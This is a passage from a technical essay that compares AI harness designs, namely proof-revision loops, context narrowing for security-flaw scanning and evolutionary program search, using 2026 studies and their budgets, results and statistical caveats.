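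The loop solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in a later version of the paper, also with Grok 4 and GPT-5. The baseline took the best of 32 candidate solutions from each model and scored 31.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% with Grok 4 and 38.1% with GPT-5. The gap is very large, even though this baseline is much stronger than a single call. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because the loop and the baseline did not have matched budgets, and a loop that restarts until some proof passes five checks is partly a best-of-n method with a strict checker. The arithmetic of acceptance rates favors that method for hard problems. Six problems is also a very small sample.

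Aletheia, from Google DeepMind, applies the same cycle to research problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent that generates, verifies and revises a proof, and can search the literature. Its best outside test is the first batch of First Proof, ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. Aletheia's developers released solutions to six of them. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had at least three mathematicians grade each solution without knowing which system had written it. The graders unanimously accepted five and disagreed about the sixth. OpenAI released solutions to all ten problems, and the graders unanimously accepted three, disagreed about four and unanimously rejected three.

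Five good proofs out of six are more useful to a reader than three out of ten, so part of Aletheia's advantage may be that it held back the proofs it couldn't verify. But the two companies used different models, so the comparison doesn't show how Gemini would have done on the same problems in a single call.

### Easy problems

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared one system with and without a self-check loop in *Discover and Prove*, which was partly inspired by Huang and Yang's work. Their problems ask for an answer as well as a proof ("find all x such that..."), and the Lean statement leaves the answer blank. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, first works out the answer in ordinary language, checking and correcting itself up to 30 times. It then writes the answer into the Lean statement, and a specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, makes 32 attempts at the formal proof.

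| Benchmark | Right answers with loop | Right answers without | Theorems proved with loop | Theorems proved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 293 of 340 | 265 of 340 | 36 of 660 | 32 of 660 |
| FIMO (olympiad shortlist) | 43 of 70 | 38 of 70 | 3 of 149 | 3 of 149 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 32 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 9 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| miniF2F (mostly school level) | 197 of 197 | 197 of 197 | 201 of 244 | 204 of 244 |

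Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop helps on hard benchmarks but is unnecessary on easier ones, where it may even add noise by making the model doubt itself. Their conclusion about where the loop helps holds up. On miniF2F, the model got every answer right without the loop, so checking could not have raised its score.

The evidence that checking does harm is thinner. The miniF2F answers were all correct with and without the loop, so wrong answers can't explain the three lost theorems. The losses must come from how the model rewrote the Lean statement or from luck in the prover's 32 attempts. On CombiBench the loop found three more right answers but the system proved one theorem fewer, which also looks like luck. Zou and colleagues also found little sign of harm. On the 30 problems that all four of their models first got right, process verification lost a little accuracy and Self-Refine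 lost none.

The table also shows that better answers help little when the next stage is weak. On PutnamBench, the loop produced 28 more correct answers but only four more proofs, because the prover failed on most of the statements it received. Ten rounds of checking gave nearly all the benefit of the default 30.

### Two loops with the same model and the same cap

Most of these comparisons are between a loop and a much cheaper method. But Zhao and colleagues compared their harness, Research Math Agents, with a simpler loop that had the same model (Claude Opus 4.8), tools and spending cap.

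Research Math Agents works in rounds. Several critics read the current proof. One looks for logical gaps, one scores completeness, and one checks whether the proof has changed the problem into an easier one. A program extracts the proof's claims and the dependencies between them. The harness ranks the gaps by how much of the proof depends on them, and the model repairs up to five, each in its own call. A literature search follows, then a simulated meeting of mathematicians that proposes a larger revision, and finally an evaluation. The harness saves everything in a structured store and selects from it what each call needs. The loop stops when the proof passes the completeness check with no critical gap open, when two rounds bring no progress, or when it reaches its budget or round limit.

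The competing method, Generic Iterative Revision, is the plain version of the algorithm. It makes one model call at a time, giving each call the problem, the latest draft and a few recent iterations. The model returns either a revised proof or a statement that it found no issues, which ends the run.

Both loops worked on 30 questions from research papers, with a cap of $100 per problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, Research Math Agents averaged 8.5 and Generic Iterative Revision averaged 4.5. When Zhao and colleagues gave Generic Iterative Revision their own rule for choosing which draft to submit, its score rose to 5.5. Better draft selection, which is easy to add to a simple loop, therefore accounted for a quarter of the gap. Research Math Agents also scored 4.5 after its first round, and five more rounds added 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

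The $100 was a limit, so the two loops may have spent different amounts. The simple loop stops as soon as the model accepts its own proof, which may be far too early. The comparison therefore partly measures the value of a stricter stopping rule.

The scores also depend on the graders. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded every proof once, and the score is the average of their grades. Opus 4.8 also wrote the proofs in both loops, so a general bias toward its own style would not favour either. But Research Math Agents revises each proof until Opus 4.8 finds no more gaps, so a proof with an error that Opus 4.8 can't detect would pass revision and then do well with Opus 4.8 as a grader.

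In one of two human checks, both loops attempted ten more problems, the second batch of First Proof, with $185 per problem. Mathematicians graded the results without knowing which loop had produced them, and passed eight from Research Math Agents and four from Generic Iterative Revision. This agrees with the models' verdict, but ten problems are too few to settle much. Even if Research Math Agents solved every problem that Generic Iterative Revision did, plus four more, an exact paired test gives p = 0.125.

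The other check compared the full system with a version that keeps summaries instead of a structured store. The model judges gave the full system 8.53 and the summary version 6.63. Mathematicians passed 25 of the full system's 30 proofs and 16 of the summary version's 30, so they ranked the two versions in the same order as the judges. People did not grade the simple loop on the same 30 questions.

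Zhao and colleagues also weakened one component at a time. Three of the resulting versions scored below the simple loop's 4.5:

- Without memory between rounds, the score fell to 2.6.
- With the entire store pasted into every call, it fell to 3.4. Some of that loss came from requests that overflowed the context window.
- Without the dedicated literature step, it fell to 4.2.

Every other weakened version scored between 5.4 and 7.5. Most of these are single runs, so their exact order means little, but the repeated runs confirm the first two. Critics, meetings and ranked repairs make results worse if the loop doesn't carry forward its findings from the previous round.

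The study has no best-of-n control. On two other benchmarks, the harness raised Opus 4.8's results from 12.5% to 42.5% of 40 research-level problems solved, and from 121 to 213 of 300 formal statements proved. But the harness was allowed to use far more compute. On the 40 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 35.0% without this harness, so switching to that stronger model would have closed three quarters of the gap.

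Spending more on the same loop did not help either. A second run on the ten First Proof problems cost $3,571, nearly twice as much as the first, and again passed eight.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score on the same ten problems. Its harness, Ansatz, passed all ten, against six for Codex and four for a baseline labeled "Plain". But models judged the proofs, and the researchers say this differs from validation by experts. One of the ten passes was also for a partial result, and the totals include searches that the researchers continued after a first run. The totals are therefore not directly comparable with the human grades in Zhao and colleagues' study.

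### Removing parts of a loop on one open problem

*PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for problems where the conjecture itself may have to change. A conjecture can turn out to be false as stated but true under an extra condition, so the harness revises the conjecture along with the proof and records which assumptions each earlier result depends on. When the conjecture changes, a lemma may still be true but no longer support the new version, so the harness marks it for re-checking.

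The researchers then removed parts one at a time and ran each version on a single open problem about the speed of optimisation algorithms. The model GPT-6 Astra and human reviewers separately scored the submissions from 0 to 7.

| Version of PACE | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7 | 6 |
| Fixed layout for prompts | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed order of research steps | 6 | 4 |
| Criticises and revises the proof, without joint work on the conjecture | 5 | 3 |
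| Single pass, no iteration | 3 | 3 |
| No re-checking of old results after a change | 3 | 2 |

Without re-checking, the loop did no better than a single pass, probably because it kept building on results that no longer applied. A wrong entry in a notes file poses the same danger. But the comparison covers only one problem, with one submission per version, so differences of a point or two could easily reverse in a rerun.

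PACE's other experiments also tested plain revision, using GPT-5.6 Sol for every method. On six open problems, the human scores averaged 2.0 for a single answer, 2.5 for a generic loop of four rounds of criticism and revision, and 5.5 for PACE. The generic loop barely improved on the single answer and did worse on one problem (3 against 4).

On 51 published theorems, a single prompt produced 11 complete proofs, a prompt that also asked the model to check itself produced 14, and PACE produced 20. QED, another multi-agent proof system, cost more than a single prompt but produced only nine. The methods had different budgets, so these counts don't show what PACE would gain over repeated single prompts at the same price.

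### The proofs of late 2026

The most famous successes of AI in mathematics came without comparisons of this kind. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Unlike in the loops above, a person therefore chose the direction for at least part of the run. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

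OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, also came with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, again with the main result in Lean. Little seems to be public about how many drafts the models wrote, how often they restarted, or how much computing they used. Nobody seems to have published a single-call control for any of these results, or a run without the loop that used the same amount of computing, so they don't show whether the loop did better than the alternatives.

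A single call could not have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the form Alpöge released. At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, more than 1,300 times the longest response that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.1. Even a later version of 76,000 lines would fill about six such responses, so some harness had to combine the output of many calls. It is still unknown whether rounds of criticism and revision found the argument, or whether many independent attempts checked by Lean would have found it too.

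## Narrowing the context to one function or problem

Context focusing, which gives a call only the function, file or subproblem at issue, could beat one big call for two reasons. The model has less to overlook in a short context. A harness that works through a list also includes every piece in some call, whereas a model choosing its own way through the 300,000-line payments program opens the files that look promising and may never read the rest. A model with perfect recall of long texts would not benefit from the shorter context but could still benefit from the fuller coverage.

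PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarises a test by Eddie Zhang that shows the second effect. Zhang ran several tools on a web application with an unpublished security flaw. An autonomous agent worked for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed the flaw. Frontier models found it in only some runs. A much simpler harness, which reviewed the code file by file with a model running on local hardware, found it every time. Almost every model recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file. The file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as the agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra tokens. The test also covered only one flaw.

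### Rank, examine, filter

Most harnesses of this kind work in three stages:

1. Rank the pieces by how likely each is to matter, and drop the hopeless ones.
2. Examine each remaining piece in a fresh context, with tools for looking up whatever it refers to.
3. Filter the findings, by having another call, a test or a person try to knock each one down.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Anthropic used to look for security flaws. Claude first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5, where 1 means nothing in it could be a vulnerability. A separate Claude Code agent then starts on each file, from the highest rating down. A final agent judges whether each bug report is real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found one serious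 bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

The agent in that harness starts with the file but can also read the rest of the project and run the program. Other harnesses give the model little beyond the function or problem itself, which uses fewer tokens but is riskier.

The ranking doesn't need a model. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, used ordinary program analysis to discard every function that outside input cannot reach, and brought in Claude models only for what was left. They ran the harness on eight open-source projects:

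| Stage | Done by | Functions left |
|---|---|---|
| List all functions | Program | 64,132 |
| Keep those that outside input can reach | Program | 2,281 |
| Keep those that look exploitable | Model with lookup tools | 586 |
| Flag possible flaws | Model | 376 |
| Keep those that survive a simulated attack | Model | 190 |
| Reproduce the flaw by running a test | Program, using a test the model wrote | 144 |

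The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 per reproduced flaw. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the first filter. They did not measure recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds, so it is unknown how many flaws were in the 61,851 functions that no model read. The projects also included no comparison with a default agent harness.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company searched more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare estimates that one session of a general coding agent usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository before its context fills up. It therefore runs about fifty agents at once, each with one class of attack and a hint about where to look. Another agent, which can't report findings of its own, tries to disprove their findings. Cloudflare's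 engineers say that narrow assignments gave better findings, but they published no counts.

### What a longer context costs

Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens in one call, but current measurements still show accuracy falling as the context grows. The size of the drop varies greatly with the model and the task.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them did worse at the longer length. They also more often invented answers about things the documents never mention. GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, did so 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 41.7% to 53.9%.

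Newer models' scores fall less as the input grows. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of facts in very long inputs, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens, 64% with 500,000 and 60% with 922,000. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% throughout. Neither change was statistically significant, although Gemini's steady 11-point drop is consistent with a real but modest effect in a small sample.

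These tests compare short inputs with long ones, and longer inputs can also be harder. A cleaner design shortens the same input. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, did this on BABILong, where the facts needed for a question lie scattered through the text of old books. One version cut text out of the middle, whatever it contained. The other kept every relevant fact and removed only filler. Both cut the input to a quarter of its length. The full text appears twice in this table because Arjmandi ran it once for each version:

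| Model | Full text (two runs) | Blind cut to a quarter | Only filler cut, to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6%, 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3%, 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7%, 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1%, 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

Removing filler helped the two weaker models by 8 and 10 points and did almost nothing for the two stronger ones. Cutting text blindly hurt all four, and it hurt the stronger ones most because they had been using the removed text. So as models improve, narrowing the context has less benefit and more risk. The filler-only cut is a best case, because Arjmandi used the benchmark's known structure to decide what was relevant, and a harness in real use doesn't have that information. On a second benchmark, which uses long conversations, Sonnet 4.6 lost 11 points even with this best-case cut.

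What the filler contains may matter more than its length. A model reads its context through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, then the evidence gets the weight

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)).

If the evidence scores 12 points higher than each token of neutral text, 32,000 neutral tokens together receive about 16% of the weight, while a single near-copy of the evidence with the same score receives half.

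Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small open models. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, one model still answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with other sentences of the same form, accuracy dropped to 11–21%.

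Most of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. Liu's question has no right answer when the context contains two codes for the river and no way to tell which is correct, so the fall in accuracy partly reflects an impossible task. Sentences about the codes of other things did little harm in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the only lengths where Liu could separate the two effects. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a serious harness would use. Still, real code contains this kind of conflict. A payments program might have an old and a new version of the same retry rule, and a harness that pastes in both without marking which one is live makes the question harder.

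### Letting the model read selectively

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested narrowing the context for strong models on seven benchmarks with long inputs. The baseline put the whole input into the prompt. The alternative saved it as files and gave the model a command shell to search them and open only the parts it chose. Reading selectively changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. Belcak and colleagues estimate that it also cut costs at least fourfold.

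Not all of that gain comes from the shorter context. The shell lets a model count or search with a program, which it can't do in a single call, and each step gives it another chance to reason. The comparison therefore favors a small agent over a single call on long inputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter context.

Splitting the input among several agents also has drawbacks. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a fine-tuned open model divided long documents this way and then merged the partial answers. On a benchmark that requires keeping track of many items, it did worse than GPT-5.4 reading the whole document when documents were short, and matched it above 40,000 tokens. Errors in reading the pieces and merging the answers added up as documents grew.

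Most of the unneeded text in an agent's history is the output of earlier steps. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* that models on long web searches give up or guess well before their windows are full, which is one reason web-research harnesses reset the context. On six benchmarks of coding, search and tool use, Belcak and colleagues had the model replace its history with a summary whenever it passed a threshold, under total limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when each context allowed one action and only a written summary carried over to the next step, GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 2.0 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 lower on a set of command-line tasks, and Opus 4.5 scored no lower.

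That is good evidence that a summary can replace the record, but weaker evidence about long contexts, because many of these runs were never long. GPT-5.6 Sol's median run on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 18,000 tokens with its full history, so a 48,000-token limit would rarely have forced it to summarise. The model scored highest with that limit, 88.8% against 84.4%, but rerun noise may explain much of the difference.

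### The same model in a tight window and a wide one

The savings matter more when the window is small, as it often is for models running on a company's own machines. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the harness settings. The control resent the whole conversation at every step and stopped when it no longer fit. Once the prompt reached half the window, the other setting kept the four newest tool results in full and only the beginning and end of the older ones. It also blocked a few predictable command mistakes and, when the model repeated a failing command, told it to try something else.

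The model was Qwen3.6, an open model, and the tasks were 169 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified:

| Context window, in tokens | Solved with the control | Solved with the managed context |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the tight window, the model with managed context solved 34 tasks that the control missed and missed five that the control solved. Three other open models also improved, with the largest gain from 22 to 53 solutions and the smallest from 16 to 25. The gain disappeared once the history fit comfortably in the window. The same happened on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, where the wide-window scores were 101 and 99 of 316.

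The comparison did not match budgets. In the tight window, the managed runs used 6,517 turns and 80.7 million prompt tokens, while the control used 3,280 turns and 37.8 million tokens, mostly because it often ran out of room and had to stop. A harness that only let the run continue might have produced much of the gain. The control was also weaker than a default harness, since Codex and Claude Code both compact their history when it nears the limit. Lewis ran each task once per setting and did not test the parts of the package separately.

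In the last row, the control lost 59 solutions by using a 20,480-token window instead of a 262,144-token one. Managing the context in the smaller window recovered only about half of them, so the larger window was the better option for anyone with access to it.

### The 2026 dispute over small models and security flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, and gave examples of security flaws the model had found. People then argued about how much of that success came from the model and how much from narrowing its context. Two participants, AISLE and Semgrep, ran experiments on the same two published bugs, one in the FreeBSD operating system and one in OpenBSD. Both companies sell security products, and each drew a conclusion that favors its own products.

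In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained each bug. Each model got one call and no tools. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, found the FreeBSD bug. On the subtler OpenBSD bug, one model recovered the whole explanation and another recovered part of it.

These prompts included hints. The FreeBSD prompt stated where the function's input comes from, and the OpenBSD prompt specified which behaviour of the code to think about. For a subtle bug, the second kind of hint can give away most of the answer. Fort says the results are an upper bound on what the same models would do in an unaided scan.

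Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test with a plainer prompt. Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) each made eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function, which makes 40 runs per row:

| Bug | What the model saw | Right function as its main finding | Also gave at least part of the cause | Also gave the whole cause |
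|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Whole file | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenBSD | One function | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| FreeBSD | Whole file | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FreeBSD | One function | 35 | 25 | 0 |

The counts come from the run-by-run results. In its written summary, Semgrep rates DeepSeek lower, counting the model's five non-empty answers on the single FreeBSD function as misses.

A model that sees only one function and is told to find the vulnerability has hardly anything to name except that function, so the increase from 3 runs in 80 with the file to 67 with the function is less informative than the columns about the cause. On the OpenBSD bug, most runs gave part of the cause and only four gave all of it, and one of those four then concluded that the code was safe. The scoring seems to have relied on key terms, so mentioning the right concept could count as understanding it.

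Counting only the main finding understates what a whole-file call could contribute to a pipeline. In another 18 whole-file runs, the model mentioned the right function but gave a different bug as its main finding. A research loop that checks every finding would have kept those leads.

Neither experiment tests how to choose the function, the step that matters most in practice, because someone who already knew the answer picked it. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the system, has about 35,000 files, and choosing the right one may be most of the work. Semgrep reasonably concludes that rules should narrow down the code before a model reads it, but its experiment didn't include any rules.

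### Scanning every file

AISLE avoided choosing what to examine by scanning every file. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner, which has no agent loop. For each file, one call writes a short security briefing, a second uses the briefing to look for flaws, and several more try to refute each finding with the help of a text search of the whole codebase. A last call decides whether the finding stands. The prompts still contain hints, since they target common memory errors in C and C++, but the hints are the same for every file.

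Fort also tested six models on single files that he knew to contain a bug. Before scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel, he tried them on the published FreeBSD bug and on one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The kernel scan then turned up a new FreeBSD bug, and he checked whether the other models would have caught it too. Here are the runs in which each model got the right result:

| Model | FreeBSD bug found | Quiet once FreeBSD fixed it | Newly found FreeBSD bug found | OpenSSL bug found |
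|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs here, but in two of eight runs in Semgrep's whole-file test. The briefing and the tuned prompts may explain the difference. The scoring may too, because the scanner can report several findings per file and Semgrep counted only the first. With so few runs, some of the difference could also be luck.

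The choice of bugs favored the scanner. GPT-5.4 nano had discovered the new FreeBSD bug, so a small model was already known to be capable of finding it. Fort picked the OpenSSL bug from 15 that AISLE had found earlier because the models detected it most reliably, and says that they missed some of the others entirely. The table also omits the OpenBSD bug, on which seven of the eight models had fallen short even when given the relevant function.

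In the full scan, GPT-5.4 nano read about 35,000 files in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them by the time he wrote. All of AISLE's experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

So cheap models reading everything can find real bugs that earlier reviews had missed. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, and nobody reviewed the hundreds below them, so we can't calculate the scan's false-alarm rate or recall. Without an equally expensive run of a stronger model in a default harness, we also can't tell whether reading everything was the best way to spend the money.

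### Why the filter matters so much

A scan of many pieces needs a very low false-alarm rate, because almost all of the pieces are fine. Suppose a scanner reads 35,000 files and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, giving about 350 false alarms. If ten files contain a real flaw and the scanner finds seven of them, about 2% of its alarms are real. If a second check then keeps a tenth of the false alarms and nine-tenths of the real ones, about 35 false alarms and six real flaws remain. Roughly one alarm in seven is now real, and a person can read all 41.

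The benefit depends on how good the second check is, and some checks are much worse than the one in the example. PentesterLab describes a bug-hunting harness in which about 80% of the raw findings were false. A second agent, whose only job was to disprove them, brought this down to around 60%. If that agent threw out no real findings, then for every 100 raw findings it kept the 20 real ones and 30 of the 80 false ones. That is more than a third of the false alarms, compared with the tenth assumed in the example. At that rate, 350 false alarms would become about 130.

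AISLE's two experiments give a rough idea of what a filter adds. After readers asked whether the models could recognise fixed code, Fort gave seven of them the repaired FreeBSD function. They had found the original bug every time, but they still reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired version, so their reports carried little information about whether the code was vulnerable. Three of these models also appear in the scanner's table. Given only the function, they caught the bug in nine of nine runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired version in four of nine. With the scanner's checks, they caught it in six of nine and raised a false alarm in one of nine. These samples are tiny, and the scanner appears to have counted only alarms about this particular bug, so the results would miss false alarms about anything else in the file.

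Running the program is a much stricter filter for bug reports than asking a model to judge them. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. When they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and sent 112 bugs to the developers of Firefox, all 112 were real. This filter works for faults that cause misbehavior a tool can detect. It is much less useful for a missing permission check, because a program can show one customer another customer's invoice while running normally.

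### Assigned sections or free choice

Somebody has to decide how a harness divides up the code, unless the agents choose what to work on themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment from August that compared the two approaches on 15 open-source projects, with Mythos Preview as the model.

In the first arrangement, independent agents each got a section of code within the projects' core directories. In the second, 45 agents each had their own virtual machine, an identical prompt and a shared forum. They could look anywhere and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

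| Arrangement | Findings | Tokens | Tokens per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, assigned sections | 21 | 6.5 million | about 310,000 |
| 45 coordinating agents, free choice | 266 | 27 million | about 100,000 |

The coordinating agents look three times as efficient, but about half of their findings came from outside the core directories, in areas where the independent agents weren't told to look and which may have been easier. Counting only the core directories, Anthropic judges the two arrangements comparable in tokens per finding. Dividing all 27 million of the coordinating agents' tokens by their 130 or so core findings gives about 200,000 each, which still favors them somewhat. However, the two methods ran for different lengths of time, and the experiment seems to have been run only once.

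The gain from free choice therefore came mostly from where the agents searched. Over the run, they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The harness's author could have got some of the same benefit by assigning more directories.

The two arrangements had only 12 findings in common, so the coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If the coordinating agents' roughly 130 core flaws are likewise about 57% (12 of 21) of the total, the core directories contain something like 230 flaws that these methods could find. This is a crude estimate, and the true number is probably higher, since both methods will tend to find the easy flaws.

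Assigning sections also prevents duplicated work. Agents built on the same model make similar choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Without a forum or an assignment, 45 such agents would probably start on many of the same files, which Carlini and colleagues give as a reason for starting each agent on a different file.

### Faults that don't fit in one piece

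The double charge in the payments program could come from two functions that are each correct alone. Security flaws also often depend on code outside the function being checked. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 138 functions with known vulnerabilities and asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each function's own code was enough to reach the right verdict. For 99 of them, or 71.7%, it wasn't. In 60% of those 99, the missing evidence was in a function that the vulnerable one calls. In the rest, it was in the checks its callers make, the earlier path of the data, or definitions elsewhere. The model made these judgements after reading a summary of the confirmed flaw, so the exact share is uncertain.

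Pasting in all the surrounding code brings back the long context, and *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) found that naively adding context does little to fix the problem. Korda and Evron include called functions down to three levels by default. *Antaeus* (2026), another harness for finding security flaws, includes only one level, on the ground that more would dilute the model's attention without guaranteeing that the relevant code is included.

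Lookup tools let the model fetch only what a question needs, but it has to know what to ask for. Li and colleagues trained a small model of 7 billion parameters to query a map of a program's calls and data flows. In their test, a model sees both the flawed and the repaired version of a function and succeeds only if it labels both correctly. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.3% and the trained model 37.8%. An earlier agent that could also look up callers and called functions scored only about 5%, so having the tools is not enough. Training raised accuracy and cut the average number of lookups from 7.6 to 4.3.

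Some faults can't be recognized from a function's code alone. Whether a customer should be able to see an invoice depends on what the program is for, and a function that fetches invoices correctly can look fine even when an access rule is missing. *Antaeus* has an agent study the whole repository once and describe its purpose, its users and the resources it protects, then includes that description in every function's prompt. This costs little per function, but a mistake in the description affects every call. Korda and Evron exclude missing limits, departures from a specification and errors that arise between components from the scope of their harness. Fort expects AISLE's file-by-file scanner to miss many of the more complex logical bugs that the firm's full commercial system has found.

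## Search guided by a score

On some tasks, such as writing a program that packs circles into a square, a checker can score each answer instead of just marking it right or wrong. The harness can then build on any candidate that beats the last one. Searching this way should beat independent attempts whenever good candidates lead to better ones, but at equal budgets, simple sampling has often matched elaborate searches. Search has done best where the harness also gives the model a detailed record of what went wrong.

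### One file and one number

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a very small loop of this kind. A coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model and may edit only the file that contains the model's design and training procedure.

1. The agent reads the file and the log of earlier experiments, then makes a change, for example to the learning rate.
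2. It trains the model for five minutes, whatever the change was.
3. A separate program, which the agent may not edit, measures how well the model predicts validation text, which is text kept out of training.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It logs the result and starts again, until a person stops it.

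About a hundred runs fit in eight hours. Each decision rests on one run, so the agent can mistake a lucky score for an improvement. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes and none has any effect. The first change beats the original score half the time, the second beats both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. These chances add up to about four useless changes that the agent would keep. Each lucky score also raises the score that later changes must beat, so the loop may then reject a change that helps a little. Running the current best again before each comparison would reduce both errors, but it would double the number of runs.

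The loop also has only one version to build on. It discards any change that lowers the score at first, even if a second change would then have raised the score above its earlier level.

### A population of programs

Evolutionary search avoids this by keeping many programs. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 and has not released. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a similar system with open code. Both work roughly like this:

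1. A person writes a scoring program and a starting program, which can be trivial.
2. The harness picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, favoring those with high scores.
3. It prompts a model with the parent and a few other programs for inspiration. The model returns an edited or rewritten program.
4. The harness runs the new program under a time limit and scores its output.
5. The new program joins the archive, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

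The rule for picking parents determines how widely the search spreads. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system that, when refining good programs, picks each one with probability proportional to 1/rank. With ten programs, the best is picked 34% of the time and the worst 3%. The system also runs separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange good programs. If progress stalls, it temporarily uses more of its calls for new ideas.

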